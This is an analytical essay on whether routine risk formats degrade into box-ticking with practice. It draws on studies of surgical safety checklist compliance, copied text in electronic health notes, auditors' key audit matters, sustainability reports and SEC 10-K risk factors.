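After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals as a group always reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, doubts such reports. Studies that compare records with direct observation suggest that such doubts are justified.

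The clearest comparison of what staff did with what was recorded comes from a gynaecological theatre fitted with an OR Black Box, a system that records operations. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, reviewed video of 45 planned operations. The team held a sign in and a time out every time, and a sign out in 80 per cent of cases. On average, the team completed 47 per cent of the checklist's items, while the patients' electronic records showed 89 per cent as completed.

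This is nearly pure box-ticking, since people performed the ritual, skipped half its content and recorded most of it as done. However, the evidence comes from a single theatre over three months. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues (2024), in *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance*, used the same technology on 7,243 operations at seven North American teaching hospitals and found a similar pattern. A time out took place in 98.4 per cent of operations and a closing debrief in 62.3 per cent. Teams that began by introducing themselves completed 31.3 per cent of the time-out prompts, and the others completed 18.7 per cent. Since 42.6 per cent of teams made introductions, teams completed about 24 per cent of the prompts on average. Introductions may help people to speak up, or conscientious teams may do more of everything.

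Observers in British operating theatres had seen much the same a decade earlier. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (Pickering and colleagues, 2013) covers 294 operations at five hospitals. Teams attempted a time out in 257 operations but communicated all the required information in only 141, or 48 per cent of all operations. They attempted a sign out in 26. The checklist was mandatory in the National Health Service, and the hospitals' own audits showed high compliance.

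The widest gap between recorded and observed compliance comes from a hospital in Adelaide, where patients' notes showed 100 per cent and direct observation 3.5 per cent. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues later raised the observed figure to 63 per cent by relaunching the checklist (*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, 2021). Such figures depend heavily on the scoring rule. A team that covers 18 of the 19 items scores 95 per cent if the auditor counts items, but zero if the auditor counts only complete checklists.

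Even an accurate record of completed checklists may not show who took part or how engaged they were. In an Italian teaching hospital, *Compliance with the Surgical Safety Checklist* found every form correctly filled in, but a number of surgeons admitted leaving colleagues to answer for them. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, watched 100 operations at one of the eight hospitals from the WHO study and 100 at a neighbouring hospital that had introduced the checklist independently. The WHO hospital held a time out in 99 per cent of operations, compared with 48 per cent at the neighbour. However, when the neighbour did hold a sign in or a time out, it more often had at least two of the professional groups actively engaged. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the leading of the checklist there,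 whereas nurses always led it at the WHO hospital.

The skipped items seem to be useful. In one Dutch hospital, which Urbach and colleagues discuss, the odds of death fell by 77 per cent among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist, but did not fall when teams completed only part of it. That figure is an unreliable measure of the checklist's effect, because teams are most likely to skip the list when a patient is bleeding and there is no time. Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes*, studied 4,581 patients in filmed theatres and also found lower mortality where teams performed the checklist better, though the association was far smaller and the same problem may have affected it.

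When these researchers compared records with practice, the records overstated what staff had done. None of the studies shows that practice got worse. The teams in Møller's videos, for example, may already have been skipping half the items in their first week.

### Does use fall away with time?

The most detailed month-by-month figures come from the plastic surgery department of Yekatit 12 Hospital in Addis Ababa. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* (Bashford, Reshamwalla and colleagues, 2014) describes how staff spent five months adapting the checklist, had a day of teaching and role play, and then had volunteers beside them in theatre for two weeks. The reviewers later examined the logbooks and the forms.

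| Month in 2012 | Operations under general anaesthetic | Dated forms found | Share with a form | Forms with every item filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April (from the 24th) | 18 | 3 | 17% | 1 |
| May | 46 | 41 | 89% | 14 |
| June | 39 | 24 | 62% | 7 |
| July | 34 | 19 | 56% | 2 |
| August | 45 | 24 | 53% | 7 |
| September | 33 | 8 | 24% | 0 |
| October | 36 | 15 | 42% | 2 |
| November | 38 | 7 | 18% | 1 |

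Use appears to have collapsed within six months. The share of filled-in forms that were complete also fell, from 34 per cent in May to 10 per cent (3 of 30) in September to November.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The table leaves out 46 undated forms. If all of them belonged to the last three months, the share of operations with a form in that period would be 71 per cent instead of 28 per cent. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the trend depends on the missing dates. Staff also said they had filed some forms in patients' notes, where the reviewers did not look, and that the logbook included minor cases for which they had agreed not to use the checklist.

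Across 187 forms with 22 items each, staff left 669 items blank, a fill rate of 84 per cent. They most often omitted the introductions, explaining that they all knew one another and that colleagues rarely left. They were also reluctant to confirm the procedure beforehand, because the surgeon might do a different one and the paperwork would not match. From the start, they had insisted on a form without signatures because they feared being blamed if something went wrong.

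Other boxes were filled in but meant little. When a team did the sign out, it nearly always ticked the count of sponges and instruments, although staff admitted they did not usually count them. Instead, the surgeon glanced at the wound and reported to whoever held the form. Staff did count in a few procedures, but otherwise believed that counting mattered only in abdominal surgery. The item on critical or non-routine steps was blank on 13 forms, the same number on which the whole time out was blank, so it seems that every team that started the time out filled in that box. A tick there can't show whether the surgeon mentioned a difficult graft or said nothing.

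Other hospitals have seen declines as well. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* (Gillespie and Marshall, 2015) reviewed 35 studies to find out why the checklist takes hold in some places and not in others. Where researchers had tracked completion over time, it tended to become less consistent. However, the follow-up lasted only 1 to 12 months, and the Ethiopian study is one of the 35, so the review is not fully independent of it. In *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital*, compliance dropped from 42.5 to 29.4 per cent after a campaign to promote the checklist ended. The paper cautions that these figures don't show that ending the campaign caused the drop.

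Elsewhere, checklist use held up for years. Haugen and colleagues followed a large hospital in Bergen, one of the sites of the Norwegian trial. Nurses' entries in the theatre computer system show that the checklist was used in 75 per cent of operations in 2009–10 and 88 per cent in 2017. Haugen and colleagues also surveyed staff in 2009, 2010 and 2017 about safety culture, such as teamwork and whether managers support safety. Eight of the 12 aspects improved between 2009 and 2017. These surveys are sometimes cited as evidence that checklist use lasts, but they didn't measure use.

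This rise is the opposite of decay, but it is hard to interpret. The earlier figure covers three surgical specialties and the later one covers all of them, so the change in coverage could account for some of the rise. Managers were also giving staff regular feedback on their compliance rates, and hospitals could earn money for good scores on selected quality measures, which gave people a reason to tick the boxes. Møller's videos are also a reason not to assume that an entry in a theatre computer means the team said the words.

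A hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, also kept compliance high. *Quality improvement strategy to enhance compliance* reports mean compliance of 89 per cent after the hospital adapted the list, made the case for it to surgeons and trained its nurses. The hospital monitored the results for 26 months. Compliance with the time out started at 26 per cent and afterwards ranged between 60 and 90 per cent. The WHO hospital that Hannam and colleagues observed likewise kept up its sign in and time out, though with less engagement than its neighbour. Checklist use evidently doesn't have to fall as people gain experience.

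### Is fluency to blame?

None of these studies isolates the effect of fluency, because they report results by hospital, month or phase rather than by how many checklists each person had already completed.

Loss of support is consistent with the Tunisian figures and may also fit the Ethiopian ones. Bashford and colleagues say that use fell even though volunteers and local leaders were still around, but the volunteers had attended operations to supervise the checklist for only the first two weeks. Staff turnover seems an unlikely cause in Addis Ababa, where staff said there was little of it, but it could matter a great deal elsewhere. Gillespie and Marshall found that no study in their review had reported whether changes of leadership or reorganisations had affected the checklist, so readers cannot rule these out.

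There is more direct evidence that staff tick boxes because they doubt the checklist's value, which can happen without any practice in using it. In Gillespie and Marshall's review, many doctors thought a formal list was redundant because they believed they already did what it asked. The Ethiopian staff liked the checklist as a whole but doubted particular items, and these were the ones they skipped or ticked without doing. All 16 who answered a questionnaire after the first month said that the checklist improved safety, though some may have been polite to the colleagues who had introduced it.

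Doubt and fluency can be hard to tell apart, though, because practice can cause doubt. A nurse who has asked about allergies a thousand times and almost never heard a surprising answer may decide that the question is a formality. But the introductions seemed empty because the colleagues already knew each other, and a team that had worked together for years without any checklist would have felt the same.

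The sign out is a useful comparison with the time out because much the same people do both, and they have had about as much practice with the list. In the British study, teams attempted a time out in 87 per cent of operations and a sign out in 9 per cent. At Hannam's WHO hospital the figures were 99 and 22 per cent. A difference in fluency can hardly explain gaps of that size. The Ethiopian staff explained that the end of an operation is busy, nobody had the job of leading the sign out, and they often remembered it only after the patient had left. Pickering and colleagues also found that the share of time outs in which all the information was communicated ranged from 15 to 83 per cent between hospitals. How a hospital organises the work clearly matters a lot, whatever effect practice has.

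Checklist use can decline because teams stop filling in the form or because they put less into it. In Addis Ababa, people increasingly left no form at all. Fluency should make a form easier to complete, so if it does harm, the likely sign is a list that the team always runs, but faster and with less in it over time. Møller and Riley filmed something closer to this. Bashford and colleagues similarly note that familiar teams can run through the items quickly from memory without writing anything down. They aren't sure that this makes the list less useful, though they expect some accuracy to be lost over time.

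A hospital that films every operation could use the films to settle much of this. It could count how many checklists each nurse and surgeon had done before, and see whether the same person covers fewer prompts at the two-hundredth than at the twentieth. It could then compare them with colleagues who joined later or operate less often. Existing footage might be enough, if hospitals can link it to staff rotas.

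### Copied text in clinical notes

A doctor's progress note is closer to a written risk assessment than the surgical checklist is. It has set headings, such as history, examination, assessment and plan, and the same doctor may fill them in dozens of times a week. Unlike the checklist, the note can also fill a page before the doctor types a word, because electronic record systems let the doctor copy yesterday's note, insert a template or pull in test results.

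*Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) used software that tracks where text comes from to examine 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians at a hospital in San Francisco. In a typical note, the clinician had typed 18 per cent of the text and copied 46 per cent, and the system had imported the other 36 per cent from elsewhere in the record.

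Repeated text seems to make up a growing share of patient notes. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia analysed more than 100 million notes from one health system in Pennsylvania. Half of the text duplicated something already written about the same patient. The share rose from 33 per cent in 2015 to 54 per cent in 2020. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because there is more earlier text for later notes to match.

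This is stickiness on a larger scale than in most company reports, but it is weak evidence about fluency, because about 46 per cent of the duplicated text came from a different author and newcomers can copy too. Repetition is often correct, since a heart attack in 2011 remains part of a patient's history. It becomes a problem when nobody updates the text after the patient's condition changes, for example when "lungs clear" still appears on the third day of a pneumonia.

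How often copying notes causes harm is much less certain. *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) examined 190 diagnostic errors. Doctors had pasted earlier notes into the record of the visit in 14 of these cases, and the reviewers judged that copying mistakes had contributed to the error in 5, or 2.6 per cent of the total. The study included only visits with a diagnostic error, so it cannot show whether copied notes are less accurate than typed ones, which also contain mistakes.

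## Do auditors' reports fill up with standard phrases over time?

The effect of a reasoning format over time is easier to study in company auditors' reports than in doctors' notes. Regulators gave auditors a new format on a known date, and the reports they have written in it since are public. Doctors had been writing notes under the same headings for decades before anyone measured how much they copied.

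For decades, an auditor's report said little more than whether the company's accounts had passed or failed. The financial crisis of 2008 discredited that format, because auditors had passed the accounts of companies that later went bankrupt. Critics complained that a pass or fail in standard wording gave investors no information about where the risks lay, according to *The informational content of key audit matters* (Küster, Steindl and Göttsche, 2025).

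Regulators responded by making auditors describe key audit matters (KAMs). The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) required an early version for financial years ending from September 2013, and the Netherlands followed a year later. Most other European countries started in 2016 or 2017, under a European Union law and an international auditing standard called ISA 701.

An auditor chooses the key audit matters (KAMs) from everything discussed with the company's board or audit committee, first narrowing the list to matters that needed significant attention during the audit, then selecting the most significant. The report explains why each one mattered and what the auditor did about it. A common subject is goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeded the value of its separate assets. If the business performs worse than expected, the company has to write the goodwill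 down, which accountants call an impairment.

These reports are close to a natural experiment on fluency. British auditors had no practice with the format before 2013, and afterwards the same few firms used it every year for the same companies. The FRC's *Auditor reporting* describes a sample in which four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) wrote 82 per cent of the 396 British reports. But all the auditors in a country started together, so the effect of practice is hard to separate from the effect of other changes over the same years. The people also change, because EU law limits the lead partner on an audit to seven years. It helps a little with the first problem that countries started at different times. In 2018 British auditors had about five years' practice and most of their European colleagues had about two.

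### A good start, then more of the same

The first British reports were better than the ones they replaced. Seebeck and Kaya (2023), in *The Power of Words*, found that reports became more readable and specific after the rule came in, and contained more of the auditor's own evaluation. According to a column from ACCA (2016), a professional body for accountants, an early FRC review also found that the wording had become less generic, but that auditors explained too little about their own work.

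By 2022 the FRC was reporting readers' concerns that, after "an initial burst of innovation", auditors' reports had become too long and contained too much standard wording.

Seebeck (2024), in *Back to where it started*, found that British auditors' reports had become more like the previous year's report on the same company and more like reports on similar companies, as critics had claimed. The share of boilerplate rose too. Earlier research had found that precise key audit matters had a positive effect in the capital market, and Seebeck found that similarity between reports weakened this effect.

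Seebeck concludes that audit firms gradually built up standard blocks of text for key audit matters. If so, practice affected the firm more than the individual auditor, since a newcomer can use the same blocks in their first report.

Unchanged facts could explain why a company's report stays close to last year's, but not why reports on different companies grew more alike. New rules could explain some of that. Since 2016, auditors of listed companies and other public-interest entities in the UK have had to explain how far their audit could detect fraud and other irregularities, and the FRC extended this requirement to all audits in December 2020. A required passage will tend to make reports more alike, however carefully auditors write the rest.

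Küster (2024), in *The determinants of linguistic features in key audit matters*, found that KAMs in reports from across Europe have become longer and more specific since 2016 and contain more numbers, but also more boilerplate. The study measured each KAM separately, so required passages elsewhere in the report can't account for these changes.

The British and European studies both found more boilerplate, but their results on specificity conflict. According to *Interpretations and Compliance of Key Audit Matter Disclosures in European Firms* (Yeap, Elms and colleagues, 2025), which reviews both studies, specificity declined in the British reports Seebeck studied and rose slightly in the European reports Küster studied.

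### How specificity and boilerplate can rise together

A report can become both more specific and more generic. Names and figures can take up a larger share of the text, and so can stock phrases, if the share of all other words shrinks. Here are two invented entries about the same packaging company.

| Year | Entry | Specificity | Boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The packaging division lost its largest customer in May. The directors expect new orders to replace that income within 18 months, which we checked against the order book. | 2/28 = 0.07 | 0 |
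| 2022 | The valuation of goodwill involves significant judgement. We challenged management's key assumptions, including a discount rate of 8.4% and long-term growth of 2.0%, for the £42 million held in Packaging Europe. | 4/31 = 0.13 | 17/31 = 0.55 |

The 2017 entry contains two items that a computer would count as specific (a month and a period of time), and the 2022 entry contains four. The boilerplate score is based on the assumption that the first sentence of the 2022 entry, and the words from "We challenged" to "discount rate of", are common in other reports. The 2022 entry scores higher on both measures because its author put this company's figures into a standard paragraph. The entry no longer mentions that the division lost its largest customer, which an investor would probably want to know.

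The same trend could also be harmless. An auditor might keep the sentences about the lost customer and add the standard paragraph underneath. Specificity and boilerplate would both still be higher than in 2017, and the reader would only lose time. Küster found that KAMs were getting longer, which fits this explanation better, but we can't tell from average scores which of the two cases is more common.

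### How much of a report is standard anyway?

The FRC has published boilerplate scores for the 396 British reports from 2021. They cover only one year, so they can't show a trend, but they help readers interpret a given score. FRC's *Snapshot 1* gives an average of 0.45 for banks and 0.65 for financial services companies. Many of the financial services companies are investment funds, which are often simpler businesses with fewer KAMs and much shorter reports, so standard wording takes up a larger share of each report. The lower average for banks therefore doesn't mean that their auditors think harder.

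Scores fall as reports get longer, then level off at about 0.3. Prescribed wording, which the FRC gives as the reason for this floor, can only explain part of it. If the prescribed wording came to 2,000 words, for example, it would make up 44 per cent of a 4,500-word report but only 11 per cent of a 19,000-word one, so the score should keep falling.

Shell's audit report was over 19,000 words long. Even at a score of 0.3, it would contain about 5,700 words of common phrases, which is more than the entire report on a typical large company on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. Much of this must come from ordinary grammar or from phrases that auditors repeat from one key audit matter to the next.

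The shorter reports with more standard wording also scored better on a readability formula that counts long sentences and long words. A regulator that rewarded readability alone could end up with less informative reports.

The rules will change again for financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to ICAEW's *Revised auditor reporting standards*. The FRC (2026) revised three auditing standards in June 2026, saying that reports had grown long and were often full of boilerplate. It had consulted on the changes in October 2025 after complaints about length and usability, according to its *Enhanced Auditor Reporting Feedback Statement*. Most audit reports will no longer need the passage on detecting fraud, but reports with KAMs will keep it, according to ICAS's *FRC updates UK auditing standards*, so this change alone shouldn't reduce the minimum amount of standard text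 in listed companies' reports. Auditors will also have to give their key observations on every KAM, where relevant. Anyone who compares boilerplate before and after the start date will have to separate the effect of the new rules from any change in how auditors write.

### Do auditors follow the standard better with practice?

Yeap and colleagues scored 13,797 annual audit reports against the requirements of ISA 701. The reports covered companies in 28 European countries from 2016 to 2022. The average score was 4.95 out of 7. The last column below adds up the yearly changes they found when comparing each company with itself a year earlier.

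| What earns the point | Average score | Change from 2016 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the matter was a KAM | 1.00 | None |
| Explains how the audit dealt with it | 0.99 | Almost none |
| Refers to the company's own note on the matter | 0.48 | Up by 0.16 |
| Has fewer KAMs than average | 0.57 | About 0.4 fewer KAMs per report |
| Uses fewer words than average | 0.60 | About 94 more words per KAM |
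| Uses fewer technical auditing terms than average | 0.76 | Down by 0.09 |
| Is easier to read than average | 0.56 | Slightly easier |

The first two items record only whether the auditor explained why a matter was a key audit matter (KAM) and what the audit did about it. Nearly every auditor does both, so these items can't be used to tell a thoughtful explanation from an empty one. Auditors became more selective and referred readers to the company's own notes more often, but they also wrote at greater length and used more jargon.

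The average score rose from 4.99 in 2016 to 5.05 in 2022, despite a dip to 4.86 in 2020 that Yeap and colleagues attribute to the pandemic. They call the rise a modest improvement, but even that may overstate it, because the yearly changes within the same companies add up to only about 0.015 points. Most of the rise could therefore come from changes in which companies were included, although the set of companies available for comparison differed from year to year.

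British and Dutch auditors had started earlier, and their reports scored lower than the rest in every year except 2017. Yeap and colleagues suggest that empty compliance may have become routine there, but they advise caution. The gap in scores is weak evidence because Germany, where auditors started later, had the lowest average of all the countries. It averaged 4.45, compared with 4.85 in the UK and 4.73 in the Netherlands, so national habits evidently affect the scores.

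The change over time is more suggestive. When Yeap and colleagues left out the British companies, their yearly comparisons added up to a rise in scores of about 0.14 points over six years. The figures with and without those companies together imply that British scores fell by about 0.2 over the same period. This is what one would expect if practice helps at first and harms later, since the British auditors had three more years of practice. In the UK and the Netherlands, reports also scored slightly lower, by 0.012 points, for each year the audit firm had worked for the company. There was no such association elsewhere.

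But the index doesn't measure specificity, as Yeap and colleagues acknowledge, and four of its seven points reward reports for being short, plain or selective. "Goodwill depends on forecasts. We tested them. See note 12" could earn full marks, while an auditor who added three sentences about the lost customer might lose a point for length. The British decline could therefore come from less informative KAMs or from more detailed ones, and only the first would support the worry that fluency degrades content.

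### The author or the house style?

If stale key audit matters (KAMs) come from the audit firm's templates and training, replacing the lead partner should do little to fix them. EU law makes it possible to test this, because it limits how long both the partner and the firm can audit the same company. The limit for a firm is normally ten years, although countries can allow up to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms share it.

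*Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) examined 6,103 yearly reports on 1,542 companies from 2018 to 2022 and counted how many key audit matter (KAM) topics were not in the previous report.

| Situation | Reports | KAMs per report | New topics per report | Average share of topics that were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same firm, same partner | 4,459 | 2.47 | 0.53 | 19% |
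| Same firm, new partner | 1,089 | 2.50 | 0.62 | 22% |
| New firm | 555 | 2.59 | 1.03 | 37% |

After adjusting for differences such as the company's size, industry and country, Federsel found that a new audit firm raised the share of new topics by 18 percentage points and a new partner raised it by 3. Companies that choose to change firms may have fallen out with their auditor, which could distort the comparison, but the effect was about the same when the company had reached the legal limit on how long it could keep the same firm.

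Topics hardly change when a new partner takes over, even though the new partner has no remembered answers about the company. This is the best available evidence on whether stale topics come from the author or the house style, and it points to the house style. Federsel suggests that the new partner may spend time shadowing the old one, inherits the files and most of the team, and works under the same internal guidelines. Studies in South Africa and China also found that only a change of firm brought new topics, though a Taiwanese study found that a change of partner did too.

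Fluency could still contribute, because a new partner replaces only one of the people who write the report. The manager who drafted last year's KAMs may well draft this year's. A change of firm replaces the partner, the team, the files and the template at once, so the 18 points could come from any of them.

Federsel found that topics changed less the longer an auditor had been in place, but most of the effect came from the year the auditor changed. After that, topics settled down almost immediately. A slow loss of attention should produce a more gradual decline, so this pattern is closer to the water-jar experiments, in which most people stuck to a method after using it once.

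Other research found a much larger role for the partner. Rousseau and Zehms (2020), in *Audit Partner Style in Key Audit Matter Reporting Decisions*, studied 2,819 British reports by 275 partners at 11 firms between 2013 and 2019. Adding the audit firm to a statistical model that predicted a report's KAMs improved the model's explanatory power by 2 to 5 per cent, and adding the partner as well improved it by another 11 to 22 per cent. Partners differed in how many KAMs they reported, how varied the topics were, and how they worded them. According to Federsel, the published version, *It's a matter of style* (2024), also found that auditors report on a new client much as they do on their existing ones, and that this depends more on the partner than on the firm.

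Some of this gap may be statistical, since a model with 275 partners to adjust for can fit more of the data than one with 11 firms. The two studies also address different questions. Federsel looks at what happens to one company's topics when the partner changes, while Rousseau and Zehms look for habits that a partner takes from one company to another. A partner could inherit a client's topics and still write about them in a personal style. Even so, their findings conflict to some extent on how much freedom partners have over topics.

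Rousseau and Zehms show that partners aren't all copying one central text, and they think their results should ease fears that firms issue boilerplate key audit matters (KAMs). But a partner who uses the same sentences for every client also has a stable personal style, and those sentences may be just as empty as a firm's boilerplate.

Researchers could use the study's data to test the effect of fluency more directly. The partners in the study wrote about ten reports each, and British reports name the partner who signed. Researchers could put each partner's reports in order and check whether the tenth is less specific than the second, using reports by less practised partners from the same year as a comparison.

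### New topics are not always better topics

Federsel calls the effect of a new audit firm a "fresh look" and treats it as an argument for compulsory rotation. But the study measures whether the topics changed, not whether the audits or reports got better.

A new auditor can change the topics in a report without making it more useful. Suppose a company's main risk is its goodwill. The old auditor reported goodwill and revenue as key audit matters (KAMs), and the new one reports revenue and stock. Half the topics are new, but the report no longer warns investors about goodwill. A new auditor may miss things because it knows less about the company. One Italian study that Federsel cites found lower audit quality in the first years after a compulsory change of firm, although other studies found no change or an improvement. New auditors may also want to look different from their predecessors,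 though Federsel thinks regulators' scrutiny of KAMs limits this.

Repeated topics can be a good sign. When a new firm took over, about 63 per cent of its topics had also been in the old firm's last report, compared with 81 per cent when the auditor stayed the same. That much overlap after a complete change of authors suggests that much of the repetition reflects the companies' real and lasting risks rather than lazy auditing. However, the new firm isn't fully independent, since it can read the old reports and the old firm has to hand over relevant information.

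Rotation also had little effect on how much auditors wrote. The number of KAMs barely rose with a new firm, and the number of words per KAM did not change.

### Do KAMs still warn of trouble?

A better test of content quality is whether KAMs contain accurate information about what will happen. Küster and colleagues collected 6,277 European observations from 2016 to 2021, each with a KAM about goodwill, and checked whether the company wrote down its goodwill in the following period. They trained FinBERT, a language model built for financial text, on some of the KAMs and used it to predict write-downs from the others.

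The model beat random guessing by 32.7 percentage points. All the key audit matters were about goodwill, so the model had to identify companies at risk from differences in what auditors wrote about that topic. If auditors had pasted in the same paragraph regardless of the company, the model would have had little to learn from.

Küster and colleagues then altered the text in different ways to see which parts mattered. Removing the numbers reduced the predictive power by up to 6 per cent, while shuffling the words reduced it by 23 per cent. Deleting sentences by subject showed that the most useful ones described how the company's managers and the auditor had exercised judgement. This is a problem for the usual measure of specificity, which counts numbers and names. In the packaging example, the sentence about replacing the lost income within 18 months is more like the text that predicted impairments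 than the discount rate is.

The KAMs also contained information that readers couldn't get from the company. Deleting sentences that resembled the company's notes on goodwill did not weaken the predictions. Adding KAMs to a model that already used those notes and the company's financial figures raised its predictive power by about 8 per cent. KAMs also explained about 26 per cent of the variation in the size of the write-downs. KAMs about a company's ability to stay in business predicted later warnings on that subject about equally well.

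These results show that KAMs had not become empty by 2021, despite the growth in boilerplate. They don't show that KAMs were as informative in 2021 as in 2016, because the main test pools all the years. The auditor can also influence the outcome. An auditor who has doubts about goodwill in one year's report may press the company to write it down in the next, so the KAM may predict the auditor's own later behaviour as well as the fortunes of the business. This is still useful to an investor, though slightly different from foreseeing how the business will do.

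A language model also processes every word of every KAM, whereas few investors read them all in full. Only smaller companies' share prices moved in line with the predicted risk of impairment in the days around publication. Küster and colleagues think that investors in larger companies had anticipated the information. Seebeck's results suggest that investors may also miss the information, since those who have learned to expect the same paragraphs every year may stop looking for the sentence that has changed.

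## Do organisations write better risk and impact reports with experience?

Auditors write about risks in other people's accounts. Companies, government agencies and engineers also have to write about their own risks or the harm their projects might do, and some have used the same format for decades. Sustainability reports are useful for studying whether organisations learn with experience. Most are voluntary and companies started them in different years, so in any given year some companies have far more practice than others.

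### Sustainability reports

Kim and colleagues analysed sustainability reports from 1998 to 2023, with more than 11,000 observations, each covering one company in one year. There is no objective measure of a good sustainability report, so they drew on critics' usual complaints. They used a language model to classify whether each sentence was specific, gave quantitative evidence, admitted something unfavourable to the company, or was "fluff". They based fluff on puffery, the legal term for sales talk too vague to hold anyone to. Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds* gives the example "Our aim is to be a leader in the industry". A report with 50 such sentences out of 400 has a fluff ratio of 0.125.

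Three of the findings described earlier seem to conflict but can all be true: long-time reporters wrote more concrete reports, companies learned little from experience, and those that kept reporting became less specific and less quantitative. An invented example with two companies shows how. The figures are the percentage of sentences that are specific.

| Year | Early starter (since 2010) | Late starter (since 2019) | Average report |
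|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49 | no report | 49 |
| 2019 | 48 | 32 | 40 |
| 2020 | 47 | 32 | 39.5 |
| 2021 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | 38 |

In these numbers, the early starter's usual level is 50 and the late starter's is 36. The calendar trend lowers both companies' scores by one point a year, starting in 2016. Practice adds one point at a company's second report and another at its third, then nothing more. In 2021 the early starter is 14 points ahead, but none of that lead comes from practice, because both companies have had its full benefit by then. The late starter's gains from practice cancel the calendar trend, so its score stays level for two years. The average falls sharply in 2019 because the late starter joins that year with a lower usual level.

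The real reports fit this pattern fairly well, except for fluff. Fluff increased in the average report, but according to Trellis, companies that started reporting early have published relatively less of it in recent years. Companies may therefore learn to cut empty sentences without learning to add facts.

Kim describes the declining trends as holding among both incumbents (companies that first reported in 2015 or earlier) and newcomers. Practice can't explain a decline in first reports, so that decline must have another cause, either a change affecting all companies or a change in the kind of company that starts reporting. A change affecting all companies could have affected the incumbents too, so we can't conclude that their reports declined because they had grown stale.

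Part of the decline may also come from measuring the share of sentences that contain figures, because reports grew much longer. Maximilian Müller, an accounting researcher at the University of Cologne, told Trellis that companies need more text to explain methods and assumptions as they disclose more. Suppose one report has figures in 40 of its 400 sentences, and a later one has them in 50 of 625. The share falls from 10 to 8 per cent even though more sentences contain figures. Müller worries that readers may have more trouble finding the figures in longer reports.

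Many of these companies also adopted a published framework, which is itself a reasoning format. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) covers a company's effects on society, while SASB and TCFD concentrate on what matters to investors. The team compared each company before and after adoption with companies that had not yet adopted the same framework. Adopting GRI was associated with more tables but fewer figures relative to length. SASB was associated with less fluff but also fewer figures relative to length, and TCFD with less fluff and more bad news. The frameworks may not have caused these changes, since a company may adopt one just when it was going to change its reports anyway. The results give little support to the idea that a better template produces better content overall.

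Kim suggests that companies respond quickly to demands that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a report or naming a framework. By 2022 more than 80 per cent of the reports that followed GRI also followed SASB. Reports stopped improving in specificity and candour, where critics don't agree on what a good report would contain. The result resembles the surgical checklists with every box ticked, but the cause is what readers reward, which would affect even a company's first report.

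### Company risk factors

A company with nothing to say about sustainability can usually stay silent, but since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to describe the most significant factors that make them risky in the risk-factor section of the American 10-K. Hope and colleagues explain that the SEC asks only for a description in words, which leaves companies free to be vague. Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, warned in its filing for 2009 that economic and market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called this "too broad and generic" and questioned why the risk would be unique to the company.

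10-Ks have long been getting less specific, in large part because of new rules, and they present the same puzzle as the sustainability reports. In a statistical model that adjusts for size, industry, losses and other differences, Dyer and colleagues found that each calendar year was associated with 0.74 fewer specific terms per 1,000 words, against an average of about 52, and each additional year of a company's age with 0.13 more. So older companies wrote more specifically while filings in general got vaguer. Even if experience explained the whole age difference, it would offset less than a fifth of the yearly decline. Experience may explain none of that difference, because companies that survive to old age differ from those that don't.

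In 2020, the SEC introduced rules meant to make the risk factor section shorter and better organised. Kingsley and Jaconi (2026), in *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, followed 427 large companies through their first five annual reports under those rules. The companies were the same throughout, so newcomers can't explain the results. The average section grew by nearly half a page in the fifth year, to 14.3 pages with 32 risk factors. More than half the companies used the same number of headings in all five years, and the headings were often very generic. Nearly a third kept a heading for "general risk factors" every year, against the SEC's advice. In the fifth year, 75 companies had at least 20 risk factors under a single heading.

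After five rounds of practice, these companies evidently still hadn't learned to write what the SEC wanted. They may have been thinking hard about lawsuits instead, because a longer list of warnings makes it harder for shareholders who lose money to argue that the company hid a risk. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) describes research by two of its accounting professors, Allen Huang and Amy Zang, which found that the required risk language does give companies a safeguard against litigation.

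American trade policy changed abruptly in April 2025, which was close to an unannounced test of whether report writers notice when their usual answers no longer fit. Companies must update their risk factors in the next quarterly report after a material change. Kingsley and Jaconi found that 333 of the 427 companies reported no changes. Of the 94 that updated theirs, 81 mentioned trade policy.

This looks like authors repeating a remembered answer, but there are more innocent explanations. A tariff may hardly matter to a company that buys and sells at home. Other companies may already have written that changes in trade policy could harm their business, which was as true in May as in February. A vague entry never goes out of date, so writing one saves work every quarter afterwards. The update rule may therefore encourage vague wording, which the SEC discourages.

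### Boilerplate about brand-new risks

Covid-19 was a new hazard in 2020, so companies had no earlier text about it to reuse, although they had years of practice with the format. If companies use stock phrases only for familiar hazards, their Covid-19 entries should have been specific to each company. *Covid-19 Risk Factors and Boilerplate Disclosure*, by the law professors Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard, tested something close to this using filings by 3,000 companies from 2020 to 2023. The law firm Allen Matkins quotes the paper's finding that companies copied one another in a "follow the leader" pattern, which produced a considerable amount of boilerplate.

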